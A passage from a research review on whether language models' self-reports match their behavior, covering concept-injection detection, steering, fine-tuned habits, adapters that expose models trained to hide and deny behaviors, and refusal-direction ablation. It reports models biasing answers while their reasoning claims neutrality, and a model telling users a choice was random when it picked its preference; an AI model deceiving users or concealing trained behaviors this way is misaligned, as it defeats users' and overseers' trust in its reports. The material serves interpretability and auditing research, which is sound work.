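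Detection is not fully explained by concept vectors that happen to point toward "yes", because reversing such a vector should push the model toward "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and steered with A − B and then with B − A. In 23% of pairs, both triggered detection. A single direction still contributes, because detection fell from 66% to 39% when they gave easily detected concepts the component of poorly detected ones along that direction.

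The next table shows how several interventions changed Gemma's reports. In "forced naming", the researchers began the reply with a claim of detection and let the model name the concept.

| Intervention | Detection | Forced naming |
|---|---|---|
| Return the top gates to their values without injection | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Ablate the direction that mediates refusal | 10.8% → 63.8% | Not comparable |
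| Add a trained vector to one layer | Up 75 points | Up 22 points |

In the first row, restoring the gates removed three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names, which shows that noticing and naming rely on largely different mechanisms. The second row starts lower because it used a weaker injection. Ablating refusal also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, far less than it raised detection. Post-training plausibly teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides detections they could otherwise report. The trained vector produced no false alarms on 100 concepts it had not been trained on. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly makes the model more assertive about something it already computes.

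Post-training also seems to create the ability. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The open model OLMo 3.1 32B began to tell the two cases apart at the direct preference optimization stage. Berg and Kaiser's hidden valence effect reached nearly full size at the same stage in an earlier OLMo. When Macar and colleagues ran a short version of this training, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 14 points. When they trained on only the preferred answers, the detection rate was 14 points below the false alarm rate, so the contrast between better and worse answers appears to matter.

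Zou and colleagues found a similar division without using transcoders, which may not match a model's real computation exactly. In their task, one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer select the position. When they combined the first group's output from an injection at one position with the later heads' output from an injection at another, the model usually named the latter position. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered in Gemma, but Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads at once, in smaller models doing a different task.

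### A signal that fades before the answer

A model may also detect an injection internally and still answer "no". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and then asked about the injection with the steering off. As in Berg and Kaiser's zones, the steering could affect the answer only through the stored keys and values, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from steered output.

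With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An evaluator who sampled answers would conclude that the model had not detected the injection. The researchers then applied the logit lens, which reads a provisional answer from intermediate layers. The signal emerged around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same late suppression in their two larger models. Gates like Gemma's could be the cause, but nobody has tested this in Qwen.

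Adding a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states raised the rate of "yes" answers to 39.9% after an injection but to only 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, without mentioning the mechanism. With it, accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document explaining the mechanism lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

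The controls only partly answer the confusion objection here. Injection barely moved answers to factual questions with clear answers, and random noise of equal size had almost no effect. But injection raised "yes" by up to 26 points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise on the injection question was 39 points, and under several prompts the answers to the confusing questions moved more than the answers to the injection question.

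Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. The model answered with a number from a list that they reshuffled, so a tendency to say "death" could not by itself produce the right digit. They scored the answers by mutual information, and perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits and the document raised this to 1.05, which is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about four. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits, but the model still never identified "cats" or "bread".

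This is some evidence against the view that detection carries no content. It also guards against causal bypassing better than ordinary naming does, but not completely. The injected concept may persist in the cache and make one item on the list stand out without the model detecting that it was injected. Lederman and Mahowald make this criticism, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it.

### Improbable text or an unusual state

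A steered model might also reach the right answer by judging the text. A model steered toward bread may assign a low probability to a conversation about neural networks, and it could infer from this that something is wrong. It would reach the same conclusion about anyone in that conversation, so the inference would not count as special access to its own state.

To test this, Lederman and Mahowald showed steered models a transcript and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, the models said "yes" as often as they did about themselves. At some early layers they said it much less, which Lederman and Mahowald took as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of the paper. They later found that long prompts about the model *itself* lowered detection just as much, so the length of the transcript could explain the gap. When the prompt about another model was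 short, the models said "yes" much more, though often still less than with a short prompt about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in direct access, and the control only partly rules out the objection.

In another experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the name of a concept, such as "Bread." Although this is visibly odd, neither model ever claimed an injection when there was none. This counts against the simplest form of the idea, that strange text alone is enough to trigger the report.

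In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often called these trials injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models' reports seem to track something unusual rather than the intervention itself.

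Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection in the strong sense. They note that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size would often be right without monitoring anything. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the state into words. The dispute has little bearing on whether reports ever depend on internal states, since even an anomaly detector depends on them, but it greatly affects how much of a report to believe. A report that something is unusual has good support, while "someone injected a thought about bread" goes beyond what these models can usually detect.

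### Returning to the task under steering

If a model can detect steering, it might also act on it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain something and steered them toward unrelated topics throughout the reply. Llama-3.3-70B, asked how to calculate probability and steered toward body positions, began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still on.

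Such restarts occurred in 7.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's steered replies, and 3.8% of all its steered replies both restarted and improved. For each of the four smaller models, less than 1% of steered replies did both. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. A prompt telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

The researchers then found 26 features that behave differently depending on whether a reply matches its prompt. Setting them to zero cut restarts by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and hardly affected the quality of the first attempt. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. So these features contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happen without them. About half of the 26 are more active on off-topic text, and the rest are less active.

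A model can restart without detecting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave an *unsteered* copy of the model the off-topic openings of replies that had later restarted, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and a restart caused this way would not count as introspection under Lindsey's internality criterion.

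The improvement after the restart is harder to explain this way. A separate test measured the relevance of the steered model's text, which scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

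Nobody appears to have tested whether this recovery uses the same signal as a verbal report of injection. McKenzie and colleagues call the parallel with introspection "suggestive rather than tight". The closest evidence comes from Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, who trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. According to Zou and colleagues, that study found that a model can detect steering and still go along with it.

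Llama-3.3-70B would suit the test because it restarts under steering and shows signs of detecting injections when asked. Researchers could zero the 26 features and ask the model about an injection, then suppress the components that carry the report and count restarts. Since off-topic text can trigger a restart by itself, they would also need to measure how well the model stays on task afterwards.

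## Describing habits learned in fine-tuning

The experiments described so far changed a model's activations for the length of a conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a new habit persists across conversations, and researchers can check whether the model's description of itself changes too. They can also train a model to describe itself differently and check whether its behavior changes to match.

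### Risky choices and insecure code

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of habits without naming the habits in the training data. One model learned to pick the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller sure one, though neither option was labeled as risky. Another learned to write code with security flaws. Lindsey recounts that a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it tended to choose between lotteries. Models trained on insecure code could say that their code was insecure.

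Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They included a third task from the original study, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the trained habit.

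| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest possible adapter, in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed vector taken from the small adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

### One vector for the habit and its description

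The smallest adapter has rank 1, which means that it changes a weight matrix W to W + c·baᵀ, where a and b are vectors and c is a constant. For an input x, the layer's output then changes by

c(a·x)b

The adapter can only add varying amounts of b, so finding a single direction here is unsurprising. The third row is more informative because it shows that adding the same amount of that direction to every input worked nearly as well.

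In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-64 adapter in one layer of Gemma 3 12B on the risk task. An adapter of that rank can add vectors in many different directions. They recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along the same line. The adapter had in effect learned a steering vector, and it was active even on text unrelated to risk. They also trained a vector from scratch to produce the choices, and it made the model describe itself in line with those choices.

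This is good evidence for a link between report and behavior, because the training rewarded only choices, and the change that produced those choices also produced the self-description. In models without such training, directions built from a model's own play mostly did not change its self-description, perhaps because they represented good boards of cards. A vector that has to work across many unrelated scenarios probably needs to represent risk in general.

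But the vector may simply strengthen a general concept of risk. That would make both risky options and the word "risky" more likely, without the model using any information about its own habit. Wang and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. When they projected the vector for cautious behavior onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. In early tests, they also reworded the self-description questions to remove "you", so that the questions no longer asked about the model, and the answers changed little. There were only ten questions, but the result suggests that much of the effect isn't specific to the model's view of itself.

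Lindsey thinks the single-vector result points to a partly introspective mechanism. If a general mechanism for reporting habits existed, one might expect vectors for different habits to have something in common. But Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were close to orthogonal, and a vector from one task produced matching self-descriptions in the other only 10–22% of the time. The original weights could still contain a shared mechanism, with each vector only supplying its input.

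Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey also describes, provide better evidence of something beyond a change of tone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A model has no ready-made persona for an arbitrary set of weights, so adopting a persona can't easily explain the accurate reports.

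### When the description does not keep up

Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models learned this almost perfectly, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. So a model can fail to report a strong habit that appears only on rare inputs.

A model's self-reports can also recover faster than its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in many other situations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

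In the models trained on trivia, average harmfulness rose to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fell only to 0.43 after retraining, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of the gap after retraining comes from the two smaller models, since the largest one's harmfulness fell to 0.18. Scoring may also explain part of the gap, because Vaugrante and colleagues kept the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt but averaged the self-ratings. If each response has a 5% chance of being harmful, the worst of ten will be harmful about 40% of the time, even though the model would be right to rate itself as mostly harmless.

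In another experiment, training improved the model's behavior but made its report worse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked to list what it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after training on edited recipes, and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

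The model may have lost its ability to name the ingredients more than its knowledge that it avoids them. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. This fell to 36% after training on recipes and 14% after reinforcement learning. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble writing that it avoids garlic. Agarwal also found that answers to "what ingredients would you personally use?" predicted the model's recipes with 87.8% accuracy, and concludes that the model failed only at listing its constraints on request. The 87.8% figure is hard to interpret because the recipes in that test left out garlic only 19% of the time, which doesn't fit a model that avoids all five ingredients in most dishes.

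Even an accurate self-description may contain nothing specific to the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. When asked about "capable AI agents in general", the models gave answers that predicted their own behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Fine-tuned habits such as writing insecure code are a better test of self-knowledge because a generic description of AI assistants would not include them.

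### Training an adapter to name hidden habits

Ordinary questions rarely reveal a habit that depends on a trigger. To find such habits, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known habits, intending it to make any new model it was added to describe its own habits. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling behavior and deny it. The adapter produced at least one correct description in 50 of them. It did less well on a model with 52 related habits that all served one hidden goal, getting high scores from the reward model used in training. It revealed 16 of the habits but never the goal.

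Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model instead. They first compute a behavior direction v, which is the model's average activation on prompts from its fine-tuning data minus its average on ordinary prompts. They then train the adapter on 37 generic questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds, each with the opening of an answer. The training minimizes a sum of three penalties:

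L = L_text + L_align + 10·L_English

L_text keeps the model writing normal text. L_align is the average over several layers of

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

where h is the activation while the model answers. It pushes h toward the behavior direction until their cosine reaches 0.2, and then stops. L_English keeps the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it.

The new method was tested on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behavior, such as switching to French after a rare token or adding poison to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. Five answers were sampled for each of 100 questions, and a question counted as a hit if at least one answer named the target behavior. The average hit rate was 0.66 for the new method and 0.39 for the introspection adapter. With the new method, 29% of answers described a made-up behavior, compared with 59% with the adapter.

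Some reports went beyond the training data. A model trained only on false trivia answers said that it tends to say untrue things, and it did give false answers to other kinds of questions. An automated judge classified 420 of the model's 500 answers about itself as general descriptions like this. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of those classifications, so the true number is probably much lower.

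These reports depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages of the French-switching model's training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 when the model had learned little of the habit and above 0.50 once it had learned most of it. Replacing v with a random rotation of it produced no correct reports. However, the adapter forces the behavior direction into the activations while the model answers, so the researchers supply the connection between habit and report. The method is therefore useful for auditing, but its results are weak evidence that the model would have used that connection by itself.

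Steering alone worked much worse. Adding v while asking the French-switching model about itself produced a clear English report for at most 8% of questions, compared with 89% with the adapter. At a higher strength, almost every answer was in French, including one that denied that the model had any unusual characteristics.

### A steering check that raised one report

Kutsyk and Zieliński ran another steering test to explain why their method worked poorly on one model, with a hit rate of only 0.13. They had trained this model to answer number prompts with former German cities such as Danzig, and it had begun to bring up German nationalism elsewhere. They suspected that the habit had spread to ordinary prompts, so that subtracting the activations on those prompts removed part of the habit from v.

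They isolated the trace that fine-tuning leaves on ordinary prompts:

trace = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They added this trace to three models while asking each one 12 questions about unusual behavior. The number of questions with a correct report rose by three (a share of 0.25) for the German-cities model, fell by seven (0.58) for the poisoned-recipe model and fell by one (0.08) for the false-trivia model.

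More than one of the three habits may be linked to its report, because the injected vector was only what remained of the habit on prompts that don't trigger it. Under the logit lens, the German vector promoted words such as "Germany" and "Deutschland", while the others promoted generic openings such as "Here" and "Certainly". Injecting a vector that contains nothing about poison should not make a model talk about poison. The result fits the failure to report triggers in the risk experiment, where a generic question also gave the habit little chance to be active. The fall of seven questions for the poisoned-recipe model is harder to explain, although a push toward ordinary assistant language might have displaced its reports.

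### Training the statement and watching the behavior

The reverse experiment changes what a model would say and measures its behavior. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version of this called *counterfactual reflection training*. The researchers took partial transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on 10,000 tasks and inserted a question, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be. The model wrote a reflection after being given 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone.

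Neither test included a request to reflect. In one, the model had to summarize its progress after a transcript in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. In the other, a system prompt gave it a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, and a user asked an innocent question. The table gives average dishonesty scores from 0 to 1. Training had made some J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection more active, and the ablation removed these directions.

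| Test | Original model | After training | Original, with ablation | After training, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role with a deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted-bug test, ablation removed most of the gain but left the original model's score unchanged, so it probably does not merely damage honesty in general. On the deception test, ablation made the original model worse too, so the gain should be measured by comparing the two ablated models. They differ by 0.25, compared with 0.33 without ablation, so about three quarters of the gain remained.

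The training therefore changed behavior that it never demonstrated, and on one test the change depended mainly on concepts that the model could put into words. It is less clear how far the training changes the model's actions, because both tests score what the model tells a user. The trained reflections often identify an action as deceptive, so admitting to a planted bug is similar to what the model practiced. A more demanding test would check whether the model plants the bug. Thousands of passages about honesty might also make a model more honest whatever transcripts they accompany. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated transcripts would test whether the context matters.

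### Values that shape an answer without notice

Models also acquire preferences in training that nobody deliberately planted. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether such preferences change a model's answers and whether the model says so. In their main task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of some quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet with a friend will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of answers that do,

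bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning that about 90% of their estimates favored the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

No single answer can be proved biased, so the researchers calculated the minimum number of false denials. Suppose 90 of 100 answers favor the good cause. A bias of 0.8 means that 80 of the 100 are biased. If 45 of the 90 admit the influence, mention it, or say nothing about it, they can account for at most 45 of the biased answers, so at least 35 biased answers must come with a denial. By this method, much of the bias in Claude models occurred in answers whose reasoning claimed to ignore the bet. Qwen and Gemini models often admitted aiming for the good cause.

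In one case, the donation depended on Claude Opus 4.6 giving a number below 40 million. Its estimates went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while its reasoning kept promising an honest answer. (For Claude and other closed models, the researchers mostly saw summaries of the reasoning, but the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 was, if anything, less open about the influence.)

The bias also appeared in more realistic tasks. In one, a user with a job offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about making a dull job more interesting, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 58% of its reasoning summaries in the first case and 5% in the second. In a grading task, coding agents favored answers labeled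 as coming from more capable models, although the same model had written all of them. None of the agents' messages to the user mentioned the labels.

A low score doesn't show that a model's values don't affect its answers, because the model may not have the value being tested. The bias in the donation result may not be purely moral, since it was about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and the friend had to run 200 meters naked.

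Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may sincerely try to be unbiased but lack the introspective access to notice that it is failing. Training may also have punished admissions of bias. In the task that best separates these explanations, models had to pick one of two leisure activities at random. They had rated how much they liked each activity in a separate conversation. For GPT-5.5, the ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when it could use a clock as a source of randomness, and to 0.14 with a coin-flip tool. With the clock, it often saw the time before choosing a rule for turning it into a pick.

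GPT-5.5's stated preferences predicted its behavior well, but it usually gave a false account of how it chose. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were picking the activity they preferred and then told the user that the choice was random, so a lack of introspective access can't explain those cases.

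## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases differ in whether models' reports match their behavior. The table gives the main result for each property.

| Property | Intervention | Report | Behavior | Main control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | Swap the directions for two language names | Follows the swap | Writing stays in the original language | Other questions about the same passage, whose answers do change | Eight passages, swapped only at the question |
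| Risk-taking | Steer with trait descriptions or with the model's own choices | Moves with trait descriptions, hardly with own choices | Moves with own choices, hardly with trait descriptions | Random directions | Own-choice directions may encode good odds, not boldness |
| Being tested | Fix neurons at their average | Mentions of tests nearly vanish | Refusals fall once enough neurons are fixed | Random neurons from the same layers | Some of the neurons promote refusal directly |
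| Confidence | Steer toward high or low confidence | Not measured during the same steering | Abstention falls or rises | Question difficulty and topic as rival predictors | No study measured both outputs under one intervention |
| Pain and pleasure | Steer during part of a conversation | Models almost never name pain | Choices shift | Identical text, random directions | Most evidence on reports and choices comes from different studies |
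| Planted concepts | Add a concept's vector | Sometimes notes an injection, less often names it | Rarely measured alongside the report | Trials without an injection | Models may notice only that something is unusual |
| Fine-tuned habits | Train on examples of the habit | Usually matches the habit | Changes as trained | Vectors from other habits | Training may only strengthen a general concept |

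In the language case, the report changed but the writing did not. In the risk-taking case, each output changed without the other, which makes it the clearest double dissociation. Refusals and remarks about tests both became less frequent, but the loss of the remarks explained little of the drop in refusals. Stated confidence and answer probability both seem to partly reflect the same state, and each helps predict abstention. Induced pain or pleasure changed models' choices, but the models reported almost nothing about it. Reports of planted concepts did depend on the planted state, and fine-tuning usually changed a habit and the model's description of it together.

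The labels for confidence and for pain and pleasure are the least certain. Nobody has measured stated confidence and abstention under the same steering, and in every condition of the main experiment, one of the models that never named pain also reported no change.

### Reports about the input and reports about the model

Two of the seven reports are not about the model or its answer. "This passage is in Spanish" describes the input, and "this is a test" describes the situation the input creates. The difference affects where a model can get the information. After researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, the Spanish words are still in the prompt, and later layers can work out the language from them again. When researchers plant a concept in the model, the prompt contains no evidence of it. So when a property is visible throughout the text, behavior that survives an intervention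 is weaker evidence for a separate representation.

Training also affects the two kinds of report differently. Developers have no reason to train a model to deny that a text is in Spanish, but post-training plausibly teaches models to deny having thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models detected planted concepts much more often after fine-tuning on answers that affirm having thoughts and internal states, and also after the refusal direction was ablated. A model's failure to report an internal state is therefore poor evidence that it lacks information about that state.

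Whether a report is about the input or about the model doesn't predict where gaps appear. Reports did not match behavior for the language of a text (a fact about the input) or for risk-taking (a fact about the model), but they mostly matched it for fine-tuned habits.

### Which account fits which case

A gap between report and behavior could arise because the model uses separate representations for the two, because it reads out one representation in different ways, or because it was asked in different contexts. The risk-taking case provides the best evidence for separate representations, at least in the middle layers. Models also use largely different mechanisms to notice a planted concept and to name it, so a single reply can depend on more than one mechanism.

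The confidence results fit the account in which one representation has different readouts. In Kumaran's follow-up experiment on Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction that contrasts high and low stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, even though stated confidence predicts abstention imperfectly. Fine-tuned habits also suggest a shared representation, since one vector can produce both a habit and the model's description of it. The pain results are harder to classify. A probe could identify the injected state where the model formed its report, but the model did not report it. The readout may have blocked the information, or the changed choices may depend on something in the vector other than pain.

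In several cases, the result depends on context. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a prompt that asked about injections and required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. The injections were the same as with the ordinary prompt, so someone who used only the rigid format would have wrongly concluded that Gemma couldn't detect them.

The other two cases don't clearly favor one account. The neurons linked to remarks about tests probably include some that affect those remarks and others that affect refusal. The language experiment can't show whether the model uses a separate representation of Spanish or rereads the Spanish words.

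### One workspace for reports and reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes that models use the J-space for both reports and multi-step reasoning, while dedicated circuits handle routine processing, such as continuing Spanish prose, without needing the J-space. This could explain several of the cases.

Two further results support the idea of a shared format. The input weights of later components align with J-lens vectors far more broadly than with other directions, as expected if many processes read them. The researchers also inserted concepts by adding J-lens vectors throughout the user's turn, and the model named the concept in most trials when they wrote the start of its reply as a claim of detection. When they split ordinary concept vectors, the J-space part worked nearly as well, while the remainder produced few reports even at several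 times the strength.

The proposal doesn't obviously predict the risk results. Deciding how many cards to turn over means combining stated odds, gains and losses, which looks more like flexible reasoning than routine processing. If self-description and play both used the J-space, we might expect a direction that makes a model call itself bold to make it play boldly too, but it didn't.

A defender could reply that the word "bold" is not an input to the choice, which may depend on the numbers on the board. J-space swaps worked worst for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space already. But classifying the card game as routine because trait descriptions don't affect it would be circular. Researchers could avoid this by computing a J-lens for the models in the risk study and splitting each steering direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The proposal would gain support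 if trait descriptions worked mainly through the J-space part and own-choice directions mainly through the remainder.

The valence results are awkward for a similar reason. Choosing between two zones doesn't look routine. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a choice that followed a "happy" or "sad" outcome ran through the J-space, but that prompt named the feeling and told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch. In the zone experiment, the text contains no sign of the steering. Berg and Kaiser found that the steering still affected the choice when the model's turns were empty and the prompt contained only the zone's label.

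When the model chooses, the stored valence might enter the J-space as a judgment that one zone is better. The proposal would then explain the choice, but we would also expect the model to be able to report that judgment. If valence instead affects the choice from outside the J-space, the proposal's division between flexible and routine processing is in the wrong place. Nobody has yet used a J-lens to check which of these happens.

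### What else a steering direction changes

A steering direction can carry content that its name doesn't suggest. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by steering three open-weight models toward each of about 50 behaviors and scoring the effect on 67. Of the pairs tested (one steered behavior and one scored behavior), between 33% and 50% showed a significant side effect. The median significant side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

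This limits the usual control, which compares a direction's effect with the effects of random directions. A larger effect means the direction probably carries something meaningful, but not necessarily the property it is named after. Meaningful directions unrelated to that property, such as the indoor/outdoor direction in the zone experiment, make a stronger control.

About 64% of the variation in side effects followed one pattern, in which models became either more elaborate or more terse. This could affect counts of unprompted remarks, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention a test. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so recording length alone would not be enough.

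Comparing directions geometrically doesn't solve the problem either. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Two directions can even have opposite effects on each other's behaviors. In one model, steering toward thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering toward disclosure reduced thoroughness. The near-right angles between the risk directions are therefore weak evidence of independence by themselves, and the measured effects on play and self-report are much better evidence.

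Inspecting the text from which researchers derive an intervention is also not enough to tell what the intervention will affect. Only 3 of the 147 sentences that Feng and colleagues used to find neurons in QwQ-32B contained explicit refusal wording, yet one of the neurons they list promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid".

Researchers can subtract only the unwanted components they have thought of. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that any shortcut they missed would inflate the remaining effects, so their dissociation is, if anything, understated. This is right for task instructions, which would look even less able to change behavior through risk itself if the missed shortcut were removed. The argument doesn't hold for own-choice directions, because if those encode good odds, the missed shortcut creates part of the apparent dissociation.

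Stronger steering usually makes side effects worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No activation-steering method produced the target concept better than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects overall. When the prompts were in other languages, the target effect often persisted, but fluency and relevance suffered more than with English prompts. A direction built in one context may likewise cause more side effects when a study uses it in another.

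A combined score can hide such damage. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. Most models in the seven cases are fine-tuned.

### Unusual activations and broken answers

Even a direction with the right content can push activations outside the range of normal use. One check is to steer both ways. Let E(+α) and E(−α) be the changes from the unsteered score when researchers add or subtract the direction. Then

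signed part = [E(+α) − E(−α)] / 2
common part = [E(+α) + E(−α)] / 2

Suppose adding the direction raises a score by 6 and subtracting it lowers the score by 2. The signed part is 4, and the common part, which doesn't depend on the sign, is 2. Berg and Kaiser saw a common part with some of their unrelated directions, which shifted choices the same way at both signs, as if the models disliked any steered zone. The swing in the risk experiments is twice the signed part, so it removes this disturbance from the result but also conceals it. (Detection of planted concepts is an exception, because a good detector should respond to disturbances of either sign.)

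Ablation has a similar problem, because a model that can't answer properly will appear to have lost whatever the researchers were measuring. This may have happened when Kocielnik and colleagues deleted their control directions at every layer.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* counts an ablation as successful only if the model stops refusing and its response is coherent. Without this safeguard, gibberish would have counted as a successful ablation. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating three or five directions made some responses incoherent, and the success score fell.

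### Unequal measures and missing effects

Reports and behavior can rarely change by the same amount. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so its abstention rate could hardly fall. Some outputs are also easier to change than others. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behavior is measured, not which one is steered. So if a self-report changes while behavior doesn't, the self-report might just be more sensitive.

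Researchers could compare each effect with what a plain instruction achieves. Suppose steering raises a questionnaire score by 20 points and an instruction raises it by 40, while steering adds 3 cards in a game and an instruction adds 6. Steering has half the effect of the instruction in both cases, although the raw changes look very different.

When an effect doesn't appear, the researchers may have missed the right direction. In the refusal study, a single direction controlled refusals of harmful requests, but even five directions failed to control refusal reliably when a prompt told the model to refuse everything. Ong and colleagues found no working direction for 15 to 20 of their 67 behaviors, depending on the model, even though the models can perform those behaviors.

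The sample may also be too small. With 400 requests and a refusal rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. Testing the same requests with and without the intervention can reduce the uncertainty about the change, but a nonsignificant result still doesn't show that nothing changed. Ong and colleagues report that the smallest side effect their design could detect was 0.10–0.12 points, so their null results don't rule out smaller ones.

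### A design that could separate the accounts

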